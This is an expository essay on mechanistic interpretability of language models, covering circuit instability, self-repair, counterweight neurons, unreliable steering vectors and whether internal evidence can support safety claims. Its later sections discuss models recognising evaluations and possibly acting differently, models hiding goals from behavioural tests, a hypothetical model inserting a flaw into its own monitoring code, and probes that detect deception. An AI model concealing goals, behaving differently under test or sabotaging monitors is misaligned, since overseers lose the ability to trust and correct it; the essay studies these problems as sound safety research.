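Different circuits may also describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to continue repeated sequences. Some circuits came from prompts of common words and others from prompts of rare words. The circuits looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind of word also worked for the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers conclude that the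 search for a circuit picks one of many interchangeable ones.

This makes the instability that Méloux and colleagues found less worrying, because the mechanism may be more stable than the maps, but it does not make any single map complete. If several sets of connections can each perform the task, an account that lists only one omits routes the model may use on other inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common, looser test can make circuits look far better than they are. Keeping every connection that leaves a chosen component, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

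Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a circuit is consistent within a task and specific to it. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition and science questions, with 1,000 examples of each task. For each example, they took the most important 10% of the model's parts as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured consistency as the typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared the accuracy lost when they removed the task's own circuit with the accuracy lost when they removed the circuits of other tasks.

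| Parts | Consistency | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across examples mainly because they contain much the same components for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. An account at this level is like explaining a drug by listing the stomach, the liver and the blood, which would be just as true of most other drugs. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but change from one example to the next. Features, which might have been a compromise, behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

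Li and Subramani acknowledge that the overlap between tasks may arise because a network reuses general machinery for many purposes, rather than from a fault in the method. But the choice of method also strongly affects the resulting circuits. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits that overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits one of those methods produced for two different tasks (0.56).

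### The four kinds of gap in neural networks

All four kinds of gap found in medicine also occur in these accounts. The first is describing a mechanism that does not exist. This can happen because a substitute can match a model's activations without working in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew two graphs. The first used a separate substitute for each layer and showed a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. The second used the cross-layer substitute, which merged the chain into features at the first layer. If the model builds up the idea layer by layer, the second graph shows a shortcut that does not exist. People can also mislabel features. Even for addition problems, where the researchers could check every case, they at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented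 adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

Omitted mechanisms are easier to measure in a network than in a body because the error terms have a known size, but the errors may be concentrated where an explanation is most needed. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that the substitute model matches the original better on ordinary text than on a prompt like this. Holding attention patterns fixed hides other mechanisms. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. The older A B C A B circuit explains that step.

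A known mechanism may also respond unexpectedly to a change. When Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in the original model and in the local replacement model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers, the effects diverged widely. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how strongly attention heads attend to matching labels, using prompts with twelve examples. It correctly predicted the attention on prompts with one example of each type but failed on longer prompts. Components that counteract or substitute for one another make such predictions even harder.

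The last kind of gap is the use of surrogate outcomes. Faithfulness is a surrogate for whether a circuit explains what the model does, including its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked at sentences on which GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name. The 26-head circuit, which has a faithfulness of 0.96, made the same mistake on only 15.2% of them. On the rest it chose the right name, so it did not explain the model's behaviour. These mismatches barely affect the average score because the model's mistakes are so rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 sentences), but safety arguments are often about rare failures.

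Zhang and colleagues filled much of this gap by searching 3,574 combinations of a head and a position that the original circuit had left out, and adding 63 of them. On new sentences, the circuit's agreement with the model's mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Doctors cannot search for a missing mechanism this way, because nobody has a complete list of the body's parts. But the search also needed examples of the mistakes, which researchers do not have for failures that a model has not yet shown.

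## Counteracting components and reversed effects in neural networks

Even a complete list of a network's components would not be enough to predict the effect of changing one, because other components may respond. In medicine, such responses can mask or reverse a drug's effect. Similarly, some network components offset the removal of others, and some steering vectors push a model away from the behaviour they are meant to produce.

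### Self-repair

"Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), which traced a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, reported an early case of heads compensating for others. When the heads that copy the right name to the output were disabled, other heads, which the paper called backups, began to copy it.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar between whole layers of a language model with about 7 billion weights. They gave the model factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about which sport Honus Wagner plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. It occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique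 that switches off random components during training and could teach a network to cope with missing parts.

McGrath and colleagues saw a second kind of compensation. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top answer. After the ablation, they lowered it less, which reduced the ablation's effect.

Researchers call both effects self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it using a head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to the score of the right answer:

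self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect.

In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who judged the head only by removing it would put its contribution at 0.2 instead of 0.5. If the repair were complete, the head would seem to do nothing, and the researcher might leave it out of the circuit.

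McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a component did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause. One would normally expect at least as much damage, since removal can also disrupt later components that depend on the missing output.

The smaller figure, 0.2, is the head's total effect, and it is still the right one for predicting how the model would perform without the head. The direct effect, 0.5, describes what the head does while the model is working normally. The contraceptive pill, which both causes and prevents thrombosis, likewise has a direct effect and a total effect.

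Rushing and Nanda tested the effect of removing single heads on ordinary training text, using models of several families and sizes. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the model predicted a word better without that head.

Rushing and Nanda found two partial causes of self-repair, in which a model partly compensates for the removal of an attention head. The first is that a model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size before producing its output. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves the other components' contributions larger. This step might account for about 30% of the repair. The second is a small set of neurons, different for each prompt, that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less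 when the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

### The dose of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to take over when a component is removed. In their account, some components, called counterweights, oppose others all the time, and removing the opposed component ends the opposition.

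To test this, they asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one detail, and they kept only pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that strongly influenced the verdict. Setting these neurons to their values on the partner statement cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57%.

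An ordinary ablation compares two states, with and without the component. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the core's signal in steps. If a core neuron has activation *a* on a statement, and *m* is the midpoint between *a* and its activation on the partner, they set the neuron to

*m* + *λ*(*a* − *m*).

The number *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At *λ* = 0 it has the midpoint value, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At *λ* = −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is inverted.

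Common kinds of ablation correspond to doses that researchers did not choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Many researchers would remove the neuron's signal by setting its activation to zero. On the true statement this is a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron twice as far from the midpoint as a real false statement would. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal. Replacing the activation with the neuron's average gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but in the study the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for some pairs. Replacing it with the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false.

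At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. They overwrote a component with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they had altered the core to match, and recorded how far the preference for the right answer fell. A positive contribution *E* means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They found that contributions roughly followed a straight line:

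*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and *γ* is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A counterweight has a negative *γ*. A component with a positive *γ*, which the paper calls a relay, passes the core's signal on.

Take an invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and *γ* = −2:

| Dose *λ* | Core's signal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
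| +1 | Normal | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |
| 0 | Removed | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 |
| −1 | Inverted | 0.5 + 2 = +2.5 |

The component followed the same rule throughout. But it opposed the right answer before the removal and supported it afterwards, so a researcher who saw only the first two rows might think that a backup had switched on. Testing an intermediate dose can distinguish the two explanations. At *λ* = 0.5 the rule gives −0.5, while a backup that switched on only once the signal was gone would still contribute about −1.5.

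We can use the same numbers to show how a counterweight produces self-repair. Suppose the core adds 5 to the score and nothing else responds to it. The total score is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 normally and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 without the core's signal. The score falls by 3, although the core's own contribution falls by 5. The difference of 2 is self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it, and it equals the size of *γ*.

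### How well the straight line fits

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions downstream of the core, most of them single neurons. They chose these directions from the weights alone because each one promotes or suppresses words such as "true" or "wrong". They report that 68 of the 81 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. One counterweight in Gemma promotes the word "wrong". Its contribution on true statements changed from −1.42 to +0.47 when they inverted the core's signal.

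A direction counted as following the law if its slope *γ* was reliably different from zero, but a curved response can also have such a slope. Of the 13 directions that did not count, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off. Counterweights may also be less common among components chosen differently.

A further test supports the finding that the responses are nearly straight. The researchers fitted each line to the measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variation in the new measurements. For Mistral's second-strongest counterweight, however, the line predicted no better than a simple average.

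Since the new doses lay between the old ones, any smooth curve through the first three points might have predicted the new responses well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, so the true responses bend slightly. The result is still evidence against an abrupt switch in these components. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other components might normally do nothing and become active only after an ablation.

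The law also holds only for doses from −1 to +1, which keep a core neuron within the range of values that the two statements produce. In tests at doses down to −7, most responses levelled off, so the lines overestimated their size. Only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines beyond full inversion.

They then studied the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 Small, for which other researchers had already chosen the task and the components. Of the ten heads downstream of the two they treated as the core, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The original study had labelled five of these seven as backups. Two of the other three heads hardly responded to the core.

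The tenth head's contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. This head received much of the core's signal through another head, whose response was strongly curved. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled the intermediate head along with the core, the tenth head's response became almost straight, and a line explained 97% of its variation, up from 41%.

Researchers can also partly predict these effects from a network's weights. In the four larger models, a component tended to have a larger *γ* if its input weights lined up with the core's output (the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82). Researchers could use this alignment to guess which components respond strongly to the core, but it does not show the sign of *γ*, so they would still need an experiment to learn whether those components oppose or reinforce the core.

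Counterweights may explain some of the noise in Rushing and Nanda's results. Their experiments overwrote heads with values from unrelated text, so the dose probably changed from word to word. However, those experiments covered ordinary text of all kinds, while Ahmad and colleagues studied two narrow tasks and measured only one word of output in each. The results from those two tasks are too limited to show that self-repair in general has one explanation.

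Dividing activations by their overall size is probably still a second cause. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three counteracting components they checked. But they altered the core's signal rather than deleting it, and they accept that deletion can shrink the activations as Rushing and Nanda described.

### Steering that goes the wrong way

A steering vector is more like a drug than an ablation is, because researchers add it to produce a particular effect. To make one, they usually record a model's activations on pairs of examples, one with the desired behaviour and one without. They then subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences.

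Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as whether the model would agree to a change in its goals. For each set they made a vector from 250 examples and tried it on 500 others. They measured

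effect = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) with steering − (*s*₁ − *s*₀) without steering,

where *s*₁ is the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and *s*₀ is its score for the other answer.

All seven tested ways of writing the training examples had a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of the test questions moved in the opposite direction, depending on the method. This share also varied by behaviour, from 3% to 50%.

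A question counts as reversed in these figures if the difference between the two scores falls at all, for example from 2.0 to 1.9, even if the model still gives the desired answer. The figures therefore don't show that steering changed a third of the answers for the worse.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training examples that predict how often steering goes wrong. The first is whether the differences between paired activations point in similar directions. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two activations, that a behaviour corresponds to a change of (4, 1) in half of the examples and (−2, 1) in the other half. The average, and so the steering vector, is (1, 1). Its effect on an example is roughly its product with that example's own direction:

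- first half: 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 5
- second half: 1 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −1

The average effect is +2, but the vector moves every example in the second half the wrong way.

The second property is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector. When the two groups overlapped heavily, steering was weaker and had the opposite of the intended effect on more questions.

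Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends this work and examines both predictors in more detail. Behaviours that were easy to steer also needed fewer examples to produce a stable vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

A researcher can calculate both predictors before steering the model. They indicate which behaviours are risky to steer, but not on which individual questions steering will have the opposite of the intended effect. The thesis also uses the same model and the same 36 sets of questions as the earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

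### A small part of the vector

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute the problem to a small part of the steering vector itself. They changed the vector slightly in many directions and calculated how sharply the model's behaviour curved in response. It hardly curved in most directions, but in a few, which they call sharp, the later layers greatly amplified even a small change, and the result varied erratically between inputs.

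The sharp part made up only 1 to 5% of a typical vector's squared length, but a hypothetical example shows how it could still matter. Suppose a vector has length 1 and its sharp part accounts for 4% of the squared length, so that part has length 0.2. If later layers amplify it tenfold, and its sign depends on the input and is positive for half of them, it adds +2 on half of the inputs and −2 on the rest. If the rest of the vector adds +1 on every input, the total effect is +3 or −1. Removing the sharp part would make the effect +1 on every input, which eliminates the reversals without changing the average.

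Azizi and colleagues correct the vector by subtracting the part that lies along the 15 sharpest directions. They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In a task meant to make the models write more positively, the positive sentiment score at one layer of Mistral rose from 0.67 with the ordinary vector to 0.97 with the corrected one. Another task concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The ordinary vector was supposed to make the models more willing to correct misconceptions, but it made them less honest. The corrected vector reduced this loss of honesty in all ten combinations of model and layer.

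The corrected vector did better than the sign-reversed ordinary sycophancy vector in eight of the ten combinations. If the ordinary vector had only pointed the wrong way, reversing its sign should have fixed it, so this result supports the idea that the sharp part does damage of its own. Automatic classifiers scored only 50 pieces of text for each combination, though a larger check on sycophancy gave the same result.

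The evidence that sharp directions cause reversals is less convincing. When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp part alone, 60 to 88% of inputs in the sentiment task counted as reversed, but random vectors gave rates of 60 to 86% in most of their tests. They also measure reversal differently from Braun and colleagues. They count an input as reversed if the steered model favours an undesired first word, even if it favoured that word just as much before steering.

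Removing the sharp part also hardly changed the models' first word, and it helped only over longer passages. Braun and colleagues measured reversals in a single answer, so the correction may not prevent those reversals. Both explanations could be right, since some behaviours may lack a single direction and some vectors may contain an unstable part.

### How far the medical comparison holds

Masking has a close counterpart in networks. A counterweight opposes the core in the intact model, much as the kidneys may retain salt while a drug widens the blood vessels. The sign of the invented counterweight's contribution depends on the dose and changes at *λ* = 0.25, just as the sign of the contraceptive pill's total effect on thrombosis depends on the chance of pregnancy.

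The comparison with paradoxical drug responses is weaker for reversed steering effects, because the reversal may be an artifact of the intervention. Adding a vector or setting a neuron to zero can produce activations that no ordinary text would produce. The reversal may then be weak evidence of how the model works without intervention.

Drugs are foreign to the body, as steering is to a model, and some paradoxical reactions may be signs of an overdose. But a doctor wants to know what the drug will do, so a reversal matters whatever its cause. It matters for the same reason to a developer who plans to steer a model in use. Someone who wants to predict how an unaltered model will respond to a new input has less reason to worry about reversed steering than about counteracting components, which are active all the time.

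Reversed effects are easier to confirm in neural networks than in patients. When a patient gets worse on a drug, doctors often cannot tell whether the illness would have worsened anyway. Braun and colleagues could run the model on the same question with and without steering, so they observed each reversal directly rather than inferring it from group averages.

Howick and colleagues suggested that mechanisms in the body might not behave regularly. That is not a plausible explanation for reversals in a neural network, because the same input and intervention give the same scores every time. If steering helps on one question and backfires on another, the two questions must differ in some way. The odd head in GPT-2 Small fits this pattern, since its irregular response became almost a straight line once the researchers controlled the other head.

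Even regular reversals are not always predictable in practice. Ahmad and colleagues could predict a counterweight's response to a new dose fairly well, but only after measuring that component at three other doses. Researchers can say in advance which behaviours are likely to be hard to steer, but they still have to test individual questions to find out which ones will show the opposite of the intended effect.

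## Whether interpretability could meet the medical criteria

Developers can't test a model on every input it will meet, so they would like to infer from its internal workings how it will behave on the rest. The argument goes as follows:

1. In tests, a known mechanism produced the model's good behaviour.
2. The same mechanism will operate on untested inputs.
3. Nothing else in the model will override it there.
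4. So the good behaviour will continue on untested inputs.

Suppose a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and researchers trace its refusals in tests to a feature that responds to harmful requests. Ablating the feature can support premise 1 by showing that the refusals stop without it. Premise 2 fails if the feature does not respond to a disguised request. Premise 3 fails if the feature responds but other components outweigh it late in a long task. In medical terms, premise 2 is an extrapolation and premise 3 rules out masking.

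### Why people want more than tests

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

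A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting differently. But Anthropic's system card reports that in 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated audits of the model, readouts of the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

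The general problem, as Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe it, is that a model that hides a bad property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model without that property. How serious this is depends on how reliably the model hides it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that such a model would reveal the goal in 2% of test episodes. After 200 episodes without any sign of it, the chance falls to

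(0.1 × 0.98^200) / (0.1 × 0.98^200 + 0.9) ≈ 0.2%.

If the model would never reveal the goal in a test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. Developers cannot tell from test results alone which of these situations they are in, so they want evidence from inside the model.

### Howick's two requirements

Howick first requires that knowledge of the mechanisms be complete. Researchers can intervene on any part they have identified in a network, and error terms measure roughly how much an account leaves out. But each attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt, while premise 2 requires an account that also holds for prompts nobody has tried.

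The weights are the obvious place to look for such an account, since they stay the same for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network "the way we read a computer program". One obstacle is that networks represent many features in activations with too few dimensions to keep them apart, so two features that never occur together in ordinary text can still be strongly connected. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of words and word fragments.

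Researchers would like to find and delete the connections that do nothing useful, which would leave a readable map. This is risky for a safety argument, because an untested input might activate two features together for the first time, and the deleted connection between them would then matter. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a language model with a single layer, so researchers are still a long way from a context-independent description of a large model.

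Howick also requires the reasoner to consider explicitly how complex the mechanisms are. Interpretability researchers have directly measured self-repair, counterweights and reversed steering effects, so they meet this requirement better than the doctors who prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs did. But they have measured these in particular tasks, and anyone making a safety argument has to account for the ones that affect its conclusion.

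Interpretability research also has to establish what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role, using an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect exaggerated the silenced region's own contribution.

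The distinction matters for premise 2. If refusals stop when researchers remove a feature, the feature is relevant to refusing. It might detect either harmful requests themselves or the wording that test writers typically use for them. Both accounts fit the tests, but they imply different behaviour when a harmful request is worded unusually. Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what each account predicts, including which parts of the network should not change, and then designing an intervention whose results would differ depending on which account is correct.

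### The 2020 conditions

Aronson and colleagues' conditions for strong mechanistic reasoning about coronavirus drugs can also be applied to networks:

| Condition | What interpretability supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Several systems | Researchers can look for a mechanism in many tasks and models | Most detailed accounts concern small models or narrow tasks |
| Enhancing and inhibiting | Researchers can strengthen or remove any component they have identified | Other components may respond and obscure what this one does |
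| Different methods | Researchers have many ways to remove or change a signal | The choice of method often changes the result |
| Realistic dose-response | Researchers can set a signal to any strength | Common interventions can create activations that no ordinary input would |
| Location | Researchers know exactly which component they have changed | Components share work, so damage to one may have little visible effect |
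| Time course | Researchers know the order of the calculations behind each word | Few methods follow a mechanism through a long piece of reasoning |
| Predictable variation | Researchers can vary the input as much as they like | They can rarely say in advance on which inputs a mechanism will act differently |
| Stable dose-response | Some components respond almost in a straight line to another's signal | The evidence covers two narrow tasks and a limited range of doses |

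Interpretability does best on the medical criteria that depend on experimental control. It does worst on time course and predictable variation, which matter most here because untested inputs are often long tasks or unusual situations.

Current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they act. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that most mechanistic methods implicitly study a single forward pass, the calculation behind one word or word fragment. The model then picks that word partly at random and uses it in later calculations. If researchers edit one sentence of the reasoning, everything after it may change.

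One method that the team supports estimates a sentence's importance by running the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then comparing how often the model reaches the right answer. This is closer to a clinical trial than to a description of a mechanism, because it measures the sentence's net effect without explaining it. The estimate is also imprecise, because with 100 runs from each point, chance alone can easily produce a difference of ten percentage points.

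The evidence on variation is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across stages of training, tasks and model sizes, even when different components carried it out. A mechanism might therefore be stable if researchers describe it at the right level. But Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, developers have a specific reason to doubt premise 2 for the mechanisms they most want to rely on.

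### Why not just run the input?

The extrapolator's circle that Steel describes looks harder to escape in AI than in medicine. A network has no activations for a new input until someone runs it on that input, and a researcher who inspects the mechanism then could just read the model's answer instead.

One reply is that the model's answer may not show the outcome that matters. An AI agent might write security software with a subtle flaw that nobody exploits for months, or take an irreversible action. A monitor can read the model's activations after the model computes its output but before that output takes effect. Doctors do something similar when they test patients for the HLA-B\*5701 variant before prescribing abacavir.

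The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a particular direction in the activations. Google DeepMind's team says probes need very little extra computation because they reuse calculations the model has already made. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even a probe this good would raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch 95 to 99 of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Google DeepMind's team therefore proposes using probes as a first layer, followed by more resource-intensive investigations of whatever they flag.

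Where a monitor takes its measurement also matters. Seth and Sankarapu describe a "refusal cliff" in reasoning models, where probes detected a strong internal signal to refuse that dropped sharply just before the model wrote its answer. Anyone who had treated the earlier signal as a bottleneck would have wrongly predicted a refusal, much as doctors before CAST wrongly relied on the suppression of extra heartbeats to predict survival.

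Monitoring avoids the circularity and may let developers stop bad behaviour as it happens, but it doesn't show in advance that the behaviour will be good, as the original argument was supposed to. Relying on the probe also means extrapolating from the kinds of deception researchers tested it on to the kinds that will occur in use. To predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has run, researchers need an account that covers a whole class of inputs.

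### Finding a harmful mechanism and ruling one out

As in medicine, partial knowledge is more useful for showing that a problem exists than for ruling one out. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at noticing that they were tests. Researchers made a steering vector from prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted the vector, the model apparently stopped treating the situation as a test, and they could evaluate it again.

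Knowing about one mechanism, without a complete account of the model, was enough to show that nobody could take the perfect score at face value. It did not show that the model would misbehave in ordinary use, and behaviour under steering may partly be an artifact of the steering.

Google DeepMind's team has based a strategy on this asymmetry, which it calls "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Suppose a model inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it. Investigators only need evidence about that incident to determine whether the model was scheming or confused, but to show that it would never scheme, they would have to rule out every mechanism that could lead to scheming.

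There is some evidence that looking inside a model helps people find its hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu describe a contest in which teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But the data, rather than the tools, may account for much of the difference.

Finding a suspicious feature also doesn't establish that a model has a harmful mechanism. Hu and colleagues stress that a network can represent information without using it for the behaviour in question. For example, a model that can follow a novel about a fraud presumably represents deception somewhere. Researchers must also show that the feature drives the model's actions, and even then other components might normally suppress it.

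Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments need mechanistic evidence to verify that a model has no hidden objectives. Their argument against behavioural tests also applies to much of this evidence, because a probe that finds nothing may have missed a kind of deception that was absent from its training examples. They call an assurance "fragile" if its evidence does not support its conclusion, and a claim of safety based only on current probes would be fragile by that definition. They accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide the verification alone.

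### Proofs about small networks

Current accounts of large models therefore do not meet the medical criteria, at least for showing that a model is safe. Other accounts might. For some very small networks, researchers have turned an account of the mechanism into a mathematical proof that covers every possible input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to read a short list of numbers and output the largest. One could prove how accurate such a network is by running every list, but if a list has four numbers and each can take 64 values, there are already 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists. A proof based on the mechanism can be much shorter. In simplified form, it works like this:

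1. Read from the weights how strongly the network attends to each number, and check that it attends more to larger ones.
2. Calculate the least attention that the largest number could receive on a certain kind of list.
3. Calculate how far, in the worst case, this puts the right answer ahead of every wrong answer.
4. If the right answer is still ahead, the network must be correct on every list of that kind.

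Counting the lists that pass gives a minimum for the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of this kind of proof and tested them on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave higher guaranteed accuracy.

These proofs satisfy premise 3 in a way no medical argument does, because they have to allow for every weight in the network, including those the explanation ignores. An undiscovered component therefore cannot overturn the conclusion. The proofs also avoid the extrapolator's circle, because they establish what the network does on lists nobody has tested it on.

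The main difficulty is noise, the build-up of small, patternless errors, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key challenge for the method. Suppose an explanation implies that the right answer is ahead by 3 points, but leaves out 40 small effects, each adding or subtracting 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the total by about 0.6. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 40 subtract and remove 4 points, so it fails even though the network almost always gives the right answer.

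### The dispute over group operations

Such proofs can also show that an explanation is incomplete, as in a dispute about networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another produces another rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to identify the one they produce together.

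In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with the possible answers. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and argued that it sorts the elements into blocks called cosets and uses them to narrow down the answer. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible. A third paper found that each was partly right, but that differences in method made them hard to compare.

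In the third paper, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed, and used their own account to prove minimum levels of accuracy for the networks. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

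This is a much stricter test of completeness than looking for obvious gaps. Experiments had supported both earlier explanations, but neither was complete enough to imply that the network would usually be right. Researchers relying on ordinary peer review could have used either one in a safety argument.

The result also shows how far such proofs are from being practical for large models. The proof ran only three times as fast as checking all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, and more than half of the networks did not reach the 95% guarantee. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-fragment inputs, so a proof would have to be faster than an exhaustive check by a factor far larger than three.

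Safety is also harder to define than the largest number on a list. A proof requires an exact statement of what counts as good behaviour, and nobody has one for honesty or harmlessness in general. A guarantee of 95% accuracy would still allow the rare failures that matter most. Researchers may be able to overcome these obstacles by proving narrower claims, such as that a certain signal always blocks a certain action.

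### Are large models too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the whole aim is mistaken. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he compares AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. His main argument is that models may be too complex to compress into an explanation a person can hold in mind. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short an explanation were possible, he suggests, the model would not have needed to be so large.

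A short explanation can still describe what usually happens, but Hendrycks argues that it will leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. This is a serious objection to the argument from internals, because developers want to use that argument mainly for unusual inputs.

He also cites the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the model Chinchilla used for a single task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved, which is a direct failure of premise 2.

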